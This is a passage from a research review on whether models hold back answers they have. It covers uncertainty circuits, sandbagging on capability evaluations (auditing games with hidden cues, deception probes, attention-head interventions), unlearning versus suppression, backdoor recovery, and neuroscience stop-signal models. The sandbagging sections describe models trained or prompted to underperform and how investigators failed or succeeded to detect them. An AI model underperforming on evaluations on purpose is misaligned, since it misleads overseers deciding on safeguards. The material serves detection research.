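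A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the models went on to answer in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers found that components favoring an answer acted in earlier layers. Those favoring an admission of ignorance acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Haiku, by contrast, seems to decline by default, and recognizing the subject overrides this. The two accounts come from different models and kinds of question, so both could be right.

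Late components that favor "I don't know" could hide an answer the model has. But the margin between the answer and "I don't know" is a logit difference, so it can fall without any loss of support for the answer. A small classifier trained on the activity of the components that Nguyen and colleagues identified reduced wrongly declined questions by a factor of 2.5. These models therefore had usable information about whether a question was answerable that their first word didn't reflect, but this doesn't show that they had the answer.

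### Underperformance on capability tests

A model could also score below its ability on tests because it has learned, or been told, to do so. Researchers call this sandbagging. It matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Cacioli found that clinical below-chance tests did not detect deliberate underperformance in three small models. The models answered ten-option questions, 500 in each of four subjects. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below the 10% chance level in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%.

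Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by choosing options E and F more than half the time, regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, this made it 33 percentage points more accurate than it was without the instruction. But when told to choose the least likely option, Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4%, so it could identify many right answers and avoid them. A score below chance is therefore good evidence that a model has the answers, but a model that scores at or above chance may still be underperforming.

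#### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, and another had to find out which of them were underperforming. A hidden cue restored performance in the two underperforming models, proving that they had the ability, but the investigators didn't know the cue.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could use the models' text, different prompts and probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended for deployment was one of the two that were underperforming. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

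| Approach | On the two underperforming models | On harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Found nothing suspicious in one and some suspicious mistakes in the other | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Raised one model's score by 8 points on the relevant task, but gave little sign of the other | Sometimes raised scores just as much |
| Probes for deception | Clearly elevated on one, but failed on the other | Some false alarms |
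| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores too |

The results for training include analysis done after the game, because the investigators ran out of time to try training on one model's relevant task. The investigators were also 95% confident that one of the harmless models was underperforming, although it was in effect a copy of a small model they already knew to be safe. They had expected it to be more capable, so they mistook real limitations for concealment.

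The investigators did not trust their probes enough to rely on them, but the probes worked better than they realised. They had trained the probes to distinguish a model's states when it was told to play an honest character from its states when it was told to play a dishonest one. On the model that underperformed broadly, the probes' scores were high across many tasks. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that these scores were lower when the hidden cue restored the model's performance, and that the difference remained when they controlled for whether the model's answers were correct.

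Using sparse autoencoders, which they tried only after the game, the researchers found features related to refusal and hedging in the underperforming models. But a refusal feature was also strongly active during the tests in the unmodified version of those models, which refused nothing. Finding such a feature is therefore not enough to show that a model is withholding answers. In the Haiku study, the stronger evidence was that the right answers returned when the researchers weakened the feature.

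Training was the most effective method, but it can overstate what a model was holding back. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 percentage points on hacking challenges after training on a single correct example. The hidden cue had restored only 13 points, so the training seems to have improved the model as well as removing the underperformance. A harmless model gained 10 points on a difficult science test after similar training.

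Training on examples from other tasks improved the model that underperformed broadly, but not the one that underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests improved neither. This kind of underperformance evidently doesn't depend on the ordinary tendency to refuse, unlike the errors Haiku made under harm pressure.

The main game had only two underperforming models, both made from Llama-3.3-70B, so the study can't give reliable detection rates. Both models had also learned directly when to underperform. A model that had to work this out for itself might reveal more in its reasoning, or it might better resist attempts to restore its performance.

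#### Networks of attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for changes in how attention heads vary together. They gave four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters the same 400 questions twice, with instructions to answer correctly and then with an incentive to answer incorrectly. For every pair of heads, they measured how strongly the outputs were related:

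strength of the link = −½ · sum of log(1 − ρ²)

Each ρ is a correlation between one pattern in the first head's output and one in the second's. The formula gives much more weight to strong correlations. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83, while one of 0.3 contributes only 0.05. The researchers kept the strongest 25% of links and grouped heads that were closely linked when the model answered honestly.

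When the models underperformed, links within these groups became less common in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. The share of possible links that were present fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest instruction changed it by at most 0.24 points. In the two models tested further, instructions to refuse or to answer at random didn't produce a comparable drop.

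The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links within their groups, but only at the last token of the prompt. They also tried replacing each head's output with a small learned adjustment, trained on four correct examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU when two of the models had an incentive to underperform:

| Model | Unmodified | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Learned, random heads | Learned, selected heads |
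|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.25 | 22.40 | 53.00 | 55.11 | 71.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25 | 27.05 | 64.75 | 49.65 | 70.25 |

Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy far above the roughly 25% the models would have scored if the damage had made them guess among MMLU's four options. The intervention provided no answers, so the models must have had much of the necessary knowledge. Under honest instructions, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points across all four models.

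The size of the recovery is less certain. In a separate test of Mistral on 13,228 MMLU questions, switching off selected heads improved accuracy by only 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the links. The learned adjustment also helped a good deal when they applied it to random heads, so part of its benefit comes from the training examples rather than the choice of heads.

Llama-3.3-70B clearly showed the below-chance performance that Cacioli was looking for. With an incentive to answer incorrectly, it scored 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%. The learned adjustment raised its score to 87.4%. A larger model can evidently recognise right answers and avoid them, although this prompt encouraged wrong answers specifically, not just weak performance.

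Internal methods had less of an advantage when the underperformance came from training rather than the prompt. In one Mistral model trained to underperform, starting the reply with a phrase that committed the model to the correct answer gave 57.0% accuracy. Also switching off the selected heads raised this to 57.6%, while the learned adjustment alone reached 52.3%. In a model whose underperformance was more deeply trained, the learned adjustment reached 39.2%, compared with 25.4% for the opening phrase.

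Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim that the weaker links cause the underperformance. The selected heads might lower the scores of right answers, or they might carry the instruction to underperform to later layers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so the experiment is good evidence that the models had the knowledge but weaker evidence of how they kept it out of their answers.

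### Withholding and poor prompting

A low score can mean that a model withheld its answers or that the test prompted it badly. In cases like the formatting errors in *Knowing but Not Saying*, a better prompt specifies what kind of answer to give, and the errors can occur without anything inside the model suppressing the right answer.

An improvement after a new prompt or further training shows that the original score was too low, but not why, since harmless models in the auditing games improved too. To show that a model withheld an answer, researchers have to find the cause inside it, keep the prompt the same, and restore the answer by changing only that cause. Goel and colleagues nearly met this standard with Haiku. Even there, the model may have withheld answers without planning to mislead anyone, because the feature they identified responds to harm and has little direct interaction with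 correctness.

Output-based evaluation can still reveal some of these failures. Comparing Haiku's answers to the same questions with and without the harmful statements showed that its errors didn't come from ignorance. An evaluator who had asked only the harmful versions would have seen a model that seemed to be guessing. Tests of dangerous capabilities are particularly prone to this problem because their questions may sound harmful in themselves. A model could score too low on them without refusing any.

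The reason for a low score matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on correct examples of the task before measuring its ability, which can raise a score that was low because of withholding or poor prompting. The new score may partly reflect what the model learned from the examples, but overestimating a dangerous capability is usually safer than underestimating it. The higher score alone doesn't show whether the model was concealing its abilities.

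## Whether unlearned models have lost knowledge or only hold it back

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons, from a model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers divide the data into a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so each step makes the right answers less likely. Other methods add ordinary training on the retain set, train the model to say "I don't know", or push its internal states towards random targets.

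Unlearning would ideally produce the same model as retraining from scratch without the forget set. Such retraining usually takes too much compute, so most tests check only whether the model still outputs the answers it was meant to forget. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that these tests can't be conclusive, because for any model that passes, one can build another with identical outputs whose hidden layers still contain everything the original model encoded. For example, deleting an image classifier's output unit for "bird" reduces its accuracy on birds to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

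Papers on unlearning often call knowledge "suppressed" whenever it remains inside a model that no longer outputs it. This usage covers the case of the deleted output unit, where nothing pushes the answer down. To establish suppression in the stricter sense, researchers have to show that unlearning created something that pushes the answer down.

### Neurons that oppose a forgotten fact

A model can stop giving an answer because the neurons that supported it no longer do, or because other neurons have started to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured both changes with an attribution score:

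attribution = h × ∂P/∂h

A "neuron" here is any single number in the output of an attention or MLP module, including the queries and keys. Its value is h, P is the probability of the right answer, and ∂P/∂h is how fast P rises as h increases. A neuron with a positive score supports the answer, and one with a negative score opposes it. If unlearning lowers one neuron's score from 0.10 to 0.02, the model has lost 0.08 of support. If another neuron's score falls from 0 to −0.08, the model has gained 0.08 of opposition.

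Yang and colleagues used five common methods to unlearn facts about celebrities from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. In most cases, opposition grew much more than support fell. One of the methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. When they examined this method layer by layer, they found that support fell only in the last layers, while opposition grew mainly in the attention queries and keys. Queries and keys determine where heads attend, so the new neurons may block information about the fact instead of lowering the answer's logit directly.

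The scores have two weaknesses as evidence of suppression. They use the answer's probability, so a neuron that raises a competing answer's logit also counts as opposing the answer. They also depend on how certain the model is, because a small change in logits barely moves a probability near 100% but moves one near 50% much more. Unlearning that made the model less certain could therefore enlarge both positive and negative scores, even if no neuron had changed its effect on the logits. Gradient difference did increase both, which Yang and colleagues interpret as competition between supporting and opposing neurons.

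A logit lens test gives clearer evidence that information remained. After unlearning with gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 ranked the right answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rate this far below chance suggests that the layers still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, unless training made the words in the right answers less likely after any question.

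### A remedy and how it fares under retraining

Yang and colleagues' remedy, called SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × sum of (change in attribution)²

The sum covers only parameters with negative attribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still weaken support for a fact, but adding opposition to it raises the loss.

They then retrained the unlearned Llama models on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the highest accuracy in percent on the forgotten questions, all of which the models had answered wrongly before retraining:

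| Unlearning method | After retraining on 10% of the forget set | After retraining on 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| DPO (prefers a refusal) | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 |
| NPO (disprefers the answer) | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| RMU (random internal targets) | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| KLUE (updates selected neurons) | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 |
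| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

The questions had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. Ordinary instructions never raised the Llama models above that level, so the last column is weak evidence of recovery. The first two columns are more informative. The forget set had only about 33 questions, and the researchers dropped those the unlearned model still got right, so retraining on 10% meant retraining on two or three facts. This could hardly have taught the model the others. But each percentage is based on only about 15 to 20 questions.

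SSIUU had the lowest recovery in every column, and again on a Qwen model. It was less successful on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 17.8% after unlearning to 31.8% or 37.5% after retraining on part of the forget set. With gradient ascent, it rose from 19.5% to 48.7% or 54.2%.

### Restoring a class in an image classifier

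Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to recover forgotten knowledge without any retraining. They took an image classifier that had learned ten classes and made it forget one, either birds or gas pumps. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features specific to that class in three of the later layers. For each image, they moved the unlearned model's features towards the original model's:

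new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The unlearned model's remaining layers then processed the altered state. If the model recognised the class again, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. The table gives the highest restored accuracy in percent at any of the three layers:

| Method | Birds | Gas pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 99.6 | 99.0 |
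| Finetune | 94.0 | 84.7 |
| AdvNegGrad | 100 | 82.0 |
| RandomLabel | 100 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 100 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 96.3 | 100 |
| L1-Sparse | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| UNSIR | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| SSD | 48.3 | 38.6 |
| CF-K | 27.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad-T | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| EU-K | 0 | 0 |

Only EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at zero throughout, though Bad-T came close. Eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% on both classes, including "Retrain", which retrained a general-purpose pretrained model without the forgotten class. Jang and colleagues attribute its high score to features from pretraining that retraining didn't remove.

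That result also shows that a high score proves little. The patch takes the class features from the original model and exaggerates them, so a feature that is 3 in the original and 1 in the unlearned model becomes 21. As in Rana's experiment with answer centroids, the experimenter provides the answer. The test therefore shows that later layers can still turn these features into "bird", but not that the unlearned model still computes them.

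A score of zero is also ambiguous. If the layers that EU-K resets come after the patched layer, they may have lost the ability to use the old features while earlier layers still produce them.

### An intact signal behind a silent output

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace a signal exactly. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Each output has a threshold:

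output = ReLU(score + bias)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the score for feature B is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Adding a bias of −0.1 gives outputs of 0.5 and 0. If training lowers the bias to −0.8, both sums are negative, so both outputs are zero. The scores still differ between the two cases, so restoring the old bias restores the original outputs.

In 100 such networks, the researchers gave B and another feature, A, opposite directions in the four-number state. They then trained the networks to silence B while keeping the encoder, the part that compresses the input, fixed. After training, the output detected B with an average AUC of 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring only B's bias raised this to 0.815. The recovery was partial, since the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

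A network's output can increase without recovering the signal. When the researchers took the absolute value of B's score instead, the output increased, but its AUC fell to 0.159. Feature A pushed B's score far below zero, so the altered network's output for B was highest when only A was present. A restoration test therefore needs to include inputs without the forgotten feature. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only on images of the forgotten class, where a model that answered "bird" to everything would score 100%.

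Samanta and colleagues also found cases that don't fit the simple picture of an intact signal behind a threshold:

- **An extra trainable layer.** Restoring the bias raised the AUC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression, because the layer before the output had changed as well.
- **A smooth activation function.** With GELU, which has no hard cut-off, B's output shrank to about a twentieth of its former size. Its AUC stayed at 0.851, so the signal was faint but still readable.
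- **A trainable encoder.** The weights that carried B into the network shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUC of only 0.501. A flexible probe could still detect B at 0.722, down from 0.931, but a little added noise reduced this to chance.

In the last case, training to keep the other outputs accurate weakened B because B's signal interfered with them. Training on those outputs alone shrank B's weights almost as much, and the weights didn't change when the researchers set B to zero in the inputs. Training that first hides a feature can therefore also weaken it, depending on which parts of the network are free to change.

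The researchers warn that their result doesn't show that unlearning in language models works the same way. Their features are known input values, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the network from before suppression.

### Recovery or relearning

Retraining can restore an answer by undoing suppression or by teaching the answer again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests add substantial new information to the model, and recommended keeping this to a minimum. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) had already used retraining data that didn't directly answer the test questions. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on texts about the same subjects in a different format didn't restore forgotten answers, but retraining on texts about different subjects in the same format did. The texts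 about different subjects seem unlikely to have taught the missing facts.

A more general control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model's score rises from 0% to 60% and the control model's rises only to 15%, new learning is unlikely to explain most of the recovery. If both reach 60%, the test doesn't show what, if anything, the unlearned model had kept.

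Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this comparison on image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a trigger. Editing only the last layer or a middle layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% for three kinds of trigger. After the last-layer edit, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised the rate back to at least about 76%, while the same step left a model that had never learned the backdoor at 1% to 2%. The edited model must therefore have kept most of what the backdoor depends on, and probes detected the trigger just before the last layer. Recovery took more steps after the middle-layer edit.

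Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built a similar control into a test of language models. They used three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model: the original, which had learned facts about invented authors, an unlearned version, and one trained without those facts. They copied internal states from the second and third versions into the original and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell:

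share erased at a layer = fall with the unlearned state / fall with the never-trained state

In one example, the never-trained state lowered the log-probability of "historical fiction" by 1.299 at layer 13 and the unlearned state lowered it by 0.299, so unlearning had erased about 23% of the knowledge at that layer. The score for the whole example, weighted across layers, was 0.209, while a version that used the logit lens gave 0.801. Unlearning had changed how the states represented the answer, so the lens could no longer decode it, but the original model's later layers could.

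This patch goes in the opposite direction from Jang's and carries only what the unlearned model still computes. The never-trained model shows how much the original could work out without that information. Across eight unlearning methods, scores at the settings that performed best on other measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.87. Only two methods exceeded 0.77, the threshold that best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them. The lowest score came from a method that trains the model to say "I don't know". A high score doesn't rule out general damage, because the measure is capped at 1 even if unlearning has disrupted the states more than leaving out the data would have.

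Lee and colleagues also retrained their models on the forget set for one pass. The unlearned models recovered the answers far faster than the never-trained model learned them. *UNO* (2025) reported mixed results with image generators. After brief retraining, its unlearned models recovered a forgotten attribute of faces more readily than a model retrained without that attribute, but they recovered a forgotten digit less readily.

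The never-trained model is also an imperfect standard. It may represent a forgotten class just because that class resembles others it has learned, so even successful unlearning may leave something for a probe to find. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found that models retrained separately without the same facts differed noticeably from one another, so a single retrained model doesn't give an exact target.

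Matching the retrained model's output doesn't prove that knowledge is gone either. Yang and Yeung took models that still had the facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers they were supposed to forget, which suppressed the answers without removing the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every output test, including a comparison with the retrained model on new phrasings. They note that such a model would relearn the facts instantly, so retraining it or inspecting its internals could reveal the suppression.

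### Comparing a model before and after suppression

Unlearning lets researchers create suppression in a network and compare the same network before and after. Naturally occurring suppression neurons develop along with the rest of a model's knowledge, so researchers have no matching copy without them. As with secret-keeping models, researchers know which answer to look for, but with unlearning they can also add a control model that never learned that answer.

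None of these experiments combines all the necessary steps. Yang and colleagues found neurons that came to oppose the forgotten facts, but they didn't switch off only those neurons to see whether the answers returned. Doing so without retraining would test whether the neurons were holding the answers back. Switching off the same neurons in a never-trained model would help show whether switching them off had revealed the answers or only made them more likely.

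## Stop-signal experiments and models of prefrontal control

Few of the experiments on language models show that an answer was already forming when something suppressed it. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with movement, because a cancelled action leaves no visible response to measure. They study cancellation with the stop-signal task, in which a person or animal starts a fast response and sometimes has to cancel it.

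*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard stop-signal task. An arrow appears on a screen as the go signal, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal follows after a short delay (for example, a cross replaces the arrow), and the participant tries not to press the key.

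Stopping is harder when the delay between the go signal and the stop signal is longer, so a computer adjusts the delay for each participant. It usually adds 50 ms after a successful stop and subtracts 50 ms after a failure, until the participant fails about half the time. Stop signals are rare because participants who expect them slow down and wait, which changes what the task measures.

### The race model

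In 1984 Logan and Cowan described the task as a race between two processes. The go signal starts a go process, and the stop signal starts a stop process. If the stop process finishes first, there is no response. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key despite the stop signal. In symbols:

probability of responding = probability that (go time < delay + stop time)

If the stop process always takes 220 ms, a stop-signal delay of 130 ms means it finishes 350 ms after the go signal, and only faster go processes finish before it. With a delay of 330 ms, every go process faster than 550 ms finishes first. The model therefore predicts more failures to stop at longer delays.

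It also predicts that failed stops will be faster on average than ordinary responses, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in all five of its experiments. In the first, responses took an average of 470 ms on ordinary trials and 416 ms on failed stops.

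The model assumes that the go and stop processes are independent, so a stop signal doesn't change how fast the go process runs. Researchers can then use response times from ordinary trials to infer what would have happened on trials where participants cancelled their response. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against using the model for anyone who responds more slowly on average when they fail to stop than on ordinary trials. This check catches serious violations, but passing it doesn't prove independence.

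### Estimating the time it takes to stop

The stop-signal reaction time is the estimated duration of the stop process. Suppose someone completes 400 go trials and responds on half of the stop trials. Their 200th fastest go response took 450 ms, and the average delay before the stop signal was 230 ms. The method that Verbruggen and colleagues recommend has two steps:

position in the list of go times = 400 × 0.5 = 200

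stop-signal reaction time = 450 − 230 = 220 ms

Half of the go processes finish before the stop process, so the stop process must typically finish when half of the go responses have occurred, 450 ms after the go signal. The stop process began 230 ms after the go signal, so it took 220 ms.

A simpler and more popular method subtracts the average delay from the average go time, but a few very slow responses can distort the result. If slow responses raised this person's average go time to 480 ms, the estimate would be 250 ms. The recommended method is less sensitive to slow responses. It assigns the slowest time to go trials without a response, and it becomes unreliable if the participant responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials.

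Neither method can detect whether the stop process started. If someone misses the stop signal, the failure is counted as slow stopping, and the estimated stopping time is too long. Researchers can check for this by sometimes showing the go and stop signals together. Stopping should then finish well before the response, so anyone who still responds probably never began to stop.

### How interacting neurons can look independent

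The race model describes behaviour, and its two processes need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (Schall, 2013) reviews recordings from monkeys that had to cancel rapid eye movements. In two areas that control gaze, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, "movement" neurons fire faster and faster after a target appears. The eyes move when the firing rate reaches a threshold.

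On cancelled trials, the monkey's eyes stayed still, but activity in the movement neurons began to rise towards the threshold before inhibition reversed it. When the stop signal came later, the activity got closer to the threshold before falling. "Fixation" neurons, which help keep the gaze still, became more active as the movement neurons became less active.

Schall gives two criteria for whether a neuron helps control the movement. It has to fire differently when the monkey moves its eyes than when it cancels the movement, and this difference has to begin before the stop-signal reaction time has passed. Movement and fixation neurons met both criteria. Purely visual neurons in the frontal eye field failed because they only responded to the target. In two other areas that researchers had linked to preparing eye movements, very few neurons changed their firing in time to contribute to the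 stop.

A model with independent processes predicts behaviour very well, which is puzzling if movement and fixation neurons affect each other. Boucher and colleagues resolved this in 2007 with an interactive race model, in which one go unit and one stop unit each accumulate a noisy signal. The movement begins when the go unit reaches a threshold. The model matched both the monkeys' behaviour and the activity of their neurons only if the stop unit inhibited the go unit late and strongly.

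For most of the race, the stop unit has almost no effect on the go unit, so a fast go process finishes as if there had been no stop signal. The inhibition then becomes strong enough to stop the go unit almost at once. An earlier, weaker effect would have slowed the responses that people make despite the stop signal. The inhibition is "late" because it comes late in the stop process, not because it acts in a late layer or a brain area close to the muscles.

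Later models explain stopping differently. *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* (Bompas, Campbell and Sumner, 2020) discusses one in which the stop signal restores the input that holds the gaze still, then cuts off the input to the movement unit instead of overpowering it. Lowering an answer's score differs in the same way from blocking the information that would have raised it, and behaviour alone may not reveal which happened.

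Bompas and colleagues argue that much of stopping is automatic. A sudden visual stimulus briefly interrupts eye movements even when people know they should ignore it. Movements that begin within about 70 to 100 ms after the stimulus are unaffected, fewer begin just after that, and the delayed ones follow later. When the same people saw the same stimuli with instructions either to stop or to ignore them, the interruption began at the same time in both cases. The researchers conclude that stopping begins with an automatic pause, and that a slower, deliberate signal then prevents the delayed movement.

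### Actions that start but never reach the output

Some cancelled actions reach the muscles. Jana and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of finger muscles during the stop-signal task and found small bursts, which researchers call partial responses, on many of the trials on which participants successfully stopped. The bursts appeared on 53% of these trials in the first experiment, with ten people, and 49% in the second, with 32 people.

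Two findings suggest that partial responses are interrupted responses rather than weak attempts that would never have produced a key press. The bursts had the same shape as those on ordinary trials for about the first 55 ms, then fell away after reaching about half the usual size. They were also larger when the stop signal came later, as expected if the signal interrupted a growing response.

Key presses alone cannot distinguish these trials from ones on which the participant never began to respond, so a clean output does not show that no response began. A trial without a muscle burst may also have involved a response that the brain cancelled earlier, as in the monkeys' movement neurons. In Jana's data, successful stops without a burst had the shortest delays on average, which fits this explanation.

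The proportion of successful stops with a partial response varies considerably between experiments. In *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping*, Raud, Thunberg and colleagues (2022) recorded thumb muscles in 46 people and found partial responses on 23% of successful stops. When they applied the same analysis to Jana's data, the figure was about 60%, so the detection method alone can't explain the difference.

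Raud and colleagues also found that muscle bursts on failed stops were slightly smaller than on ordinary trials. The stop signal therefore seems to affect some responses it fails to prevent, which means the two processes aren't strictly independent. A partial response also doesn't show what ended the movement. Muscle activity could fall because the brain actively inhibited the response, an opposing muscle contracted, or nothing sustained the response any longer.

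A partial response doesn't always end in cancellation either. In *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* (Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues, 2026), people pressed two buttons at once. They had to cancel the press with one hand after one colour change, but carry on as before after another. Partial responses occurred on 39.5% of successful stops and on 26.1% of trials on which people correctly ignored the signal. When a partial response occurred on an ignore trial, the first burst died away and a second one completed the press. These responses took 724 ms on average, compared with 519 ms on ignore trials without a partial response. This looks like the automatic pause that Bompas and colleagues described in eye movements.

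### Delays that have nothing to do with stopping

In the pooled results of the first two experiments by Jana and colleagues, muscle activity began to fall 147 ms after the stop signal, but the estimated stop-signal reaction time was 207 ms. This estimate comes from key presses, so it includes the delay between muscle activity and the press. When the team recalculated it from muscle activity, the estimate fell to 157 ms.

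They placed these measurements in a longer sequence by combining results from different groups of people:

| Time after the stop signal | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 ms | A burst of rhythmic electrical activity over the right frontal cortex |
| About 140 ms | Reduced excitability even in a muscle that the task doesn't use |
| About 160 ms | A fall in activity in the responding muscle |
| About 220 ms | The stop-signal reaction time estimated from key presses |

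The order of events is consistent with the frontal cortex initiating stopping, but doesn't prove that it does. The suppression of an unused muscle suggests that stopping at first affects the motor system broadly, not just the unwanted movement.

Critics of the stop-signal reaction time argued in 2026 that sensory and motor delays make up much of it. In the earlier example, if the keyboard registers every press 20 ms late, the 200th fastest go time rises from 450 to 470 ms. The participant still stops just as often at each stop-signal delay, so the average stop-signal delay stays at 230 ms. The estimated reaction time therefore rises from 220 to 240 ms, although the participant's ability to stop hasn't changed. Slow vision or a weak muscle can also lengthen the estimate.

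The critics measured these delays by finding the earliest point at which a signal affected the distribution of response times. In a new experiment with 37 people, the delays for button presses averaged 192 ms of a 266 ms stop-signal reaction time, and they explained about 40% of the differences in that reaction time between people. For eye movements, which have shorter motor delays, they averaged 60 ms of a 174 ms reaction time and explained only 7% of the differences.

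The stop-signal reaction time includes sensory and motor delays, yet clinical research often treats a long one as a sign of poor self-control. In one dataset, dimmer signals lengthened the stop-signal reaction time by 29 ms. Subtracting the sensory and motor delays reduced the difference to 11 ms, so most of the apparent loss of control came from slower vision.

As an alternative, the critics compare signals that people must obey with signals that they must ignore. Both start to affect responses at the same time, and their effects diverge later. The time between the first effect and the divergence measures how long people take to act on the instruction. It includes the time needed to tell the signals apart, so it isn't a pure measure of stopping.

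### Models of prefrontal control

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps people follow rules and goals instead of habits. Many accounts of stopping an action link the prefrontal cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that hold movements back until the brain selects one. In *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia*, Wiecki and Frank built a network that simulates these connections in the control of eye movements.

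By default, the output of the basal ganglia inhibits the superior colliculus and keeps the eyes still. "Go" units release this brake for a particular movement, and "NoGo" units strengthen it. In the simulation, a stop signal has two effects:

- **A fast, general pause.** The signal activates the right inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the prefrontal cortex. This area excites the subthalamic nucleus, which briefly strengthens the brake on all movements.
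- **A slower, selective stop.** Another prefrontal area activates the NoGo units for the planned movement. Their effect lasts after the general pause ends and keeps the movement from following.

The model's subthalamic nucleus responded about equally on successful and failed stops, so activity in a stopping area is poor evidence that the stop worked. Activity clearly differed only further downstream, where the go and stop signals meet. When a stop failed, the go signal had usually released the brake before the pause could prevent the movement.

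In Wiecki and Frank's model, weakening the connection from the inferior frontal gyrus lengthened the stop-signal reaction time, as damage to that area does in people. But they had added the area because the model's other prefrontal parts were too slow to stop a movement in time. The simulation shows that such a circuit could work, but it is weaker evidence that the brain uses it. Wiecki and Frank also aimed to match general patterns in the data, not exact measurements.

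#### Suppressing irrelevant information

Prefrontal control can also act earlier, on the information that leads to a response. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) studies a task in which coloured dots move left or right. A cue indicates whether to respond to the colour or the motion, so the same dots can require different responses.

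Single neurons in this task respond to a mixture of cues, colours, motions and choices. Langdon and Engel looked for a simple circuit behind this mixture. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

neural activity = Q · x

rate of change of x = −x + ReLU(w · x + input)

Here x contains eight variables, two each for the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice. The matrix Q maps them onto the neurons, and w describes how they affect one another. If the entry in w from the motion cue to "red" is negative, for example, the cue to judge motion suppresses information about colour.

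They first trained 200 artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on the task and applied the method to them. The networks fell into three groups, and in all three the cue suppressed the irrelevant information. When the researchers weakened the suppression of colour in one network, colour began to influence its choices on motion trials.

However, a linear decoder, which works like a probe, could still read the irrelevant motion from that network's activity as easily as the relevant motion. When Langdon and Engel stimulated the network along the decoder's direction, its choices barely changed. The same amount of stimulation along the direction from their circuit model shifted its choices towards the stimulated motion. A decoder can therefore still find information that a network has suppressed, in a form that has little effect on the output.

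Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys showed similar suppression. The suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as expected if it helps them choose correctly. The researchers couldn't test this by altering the monkeys' neurons. The eight variables explained only 11% and 7% of the variation in the recorded activity.

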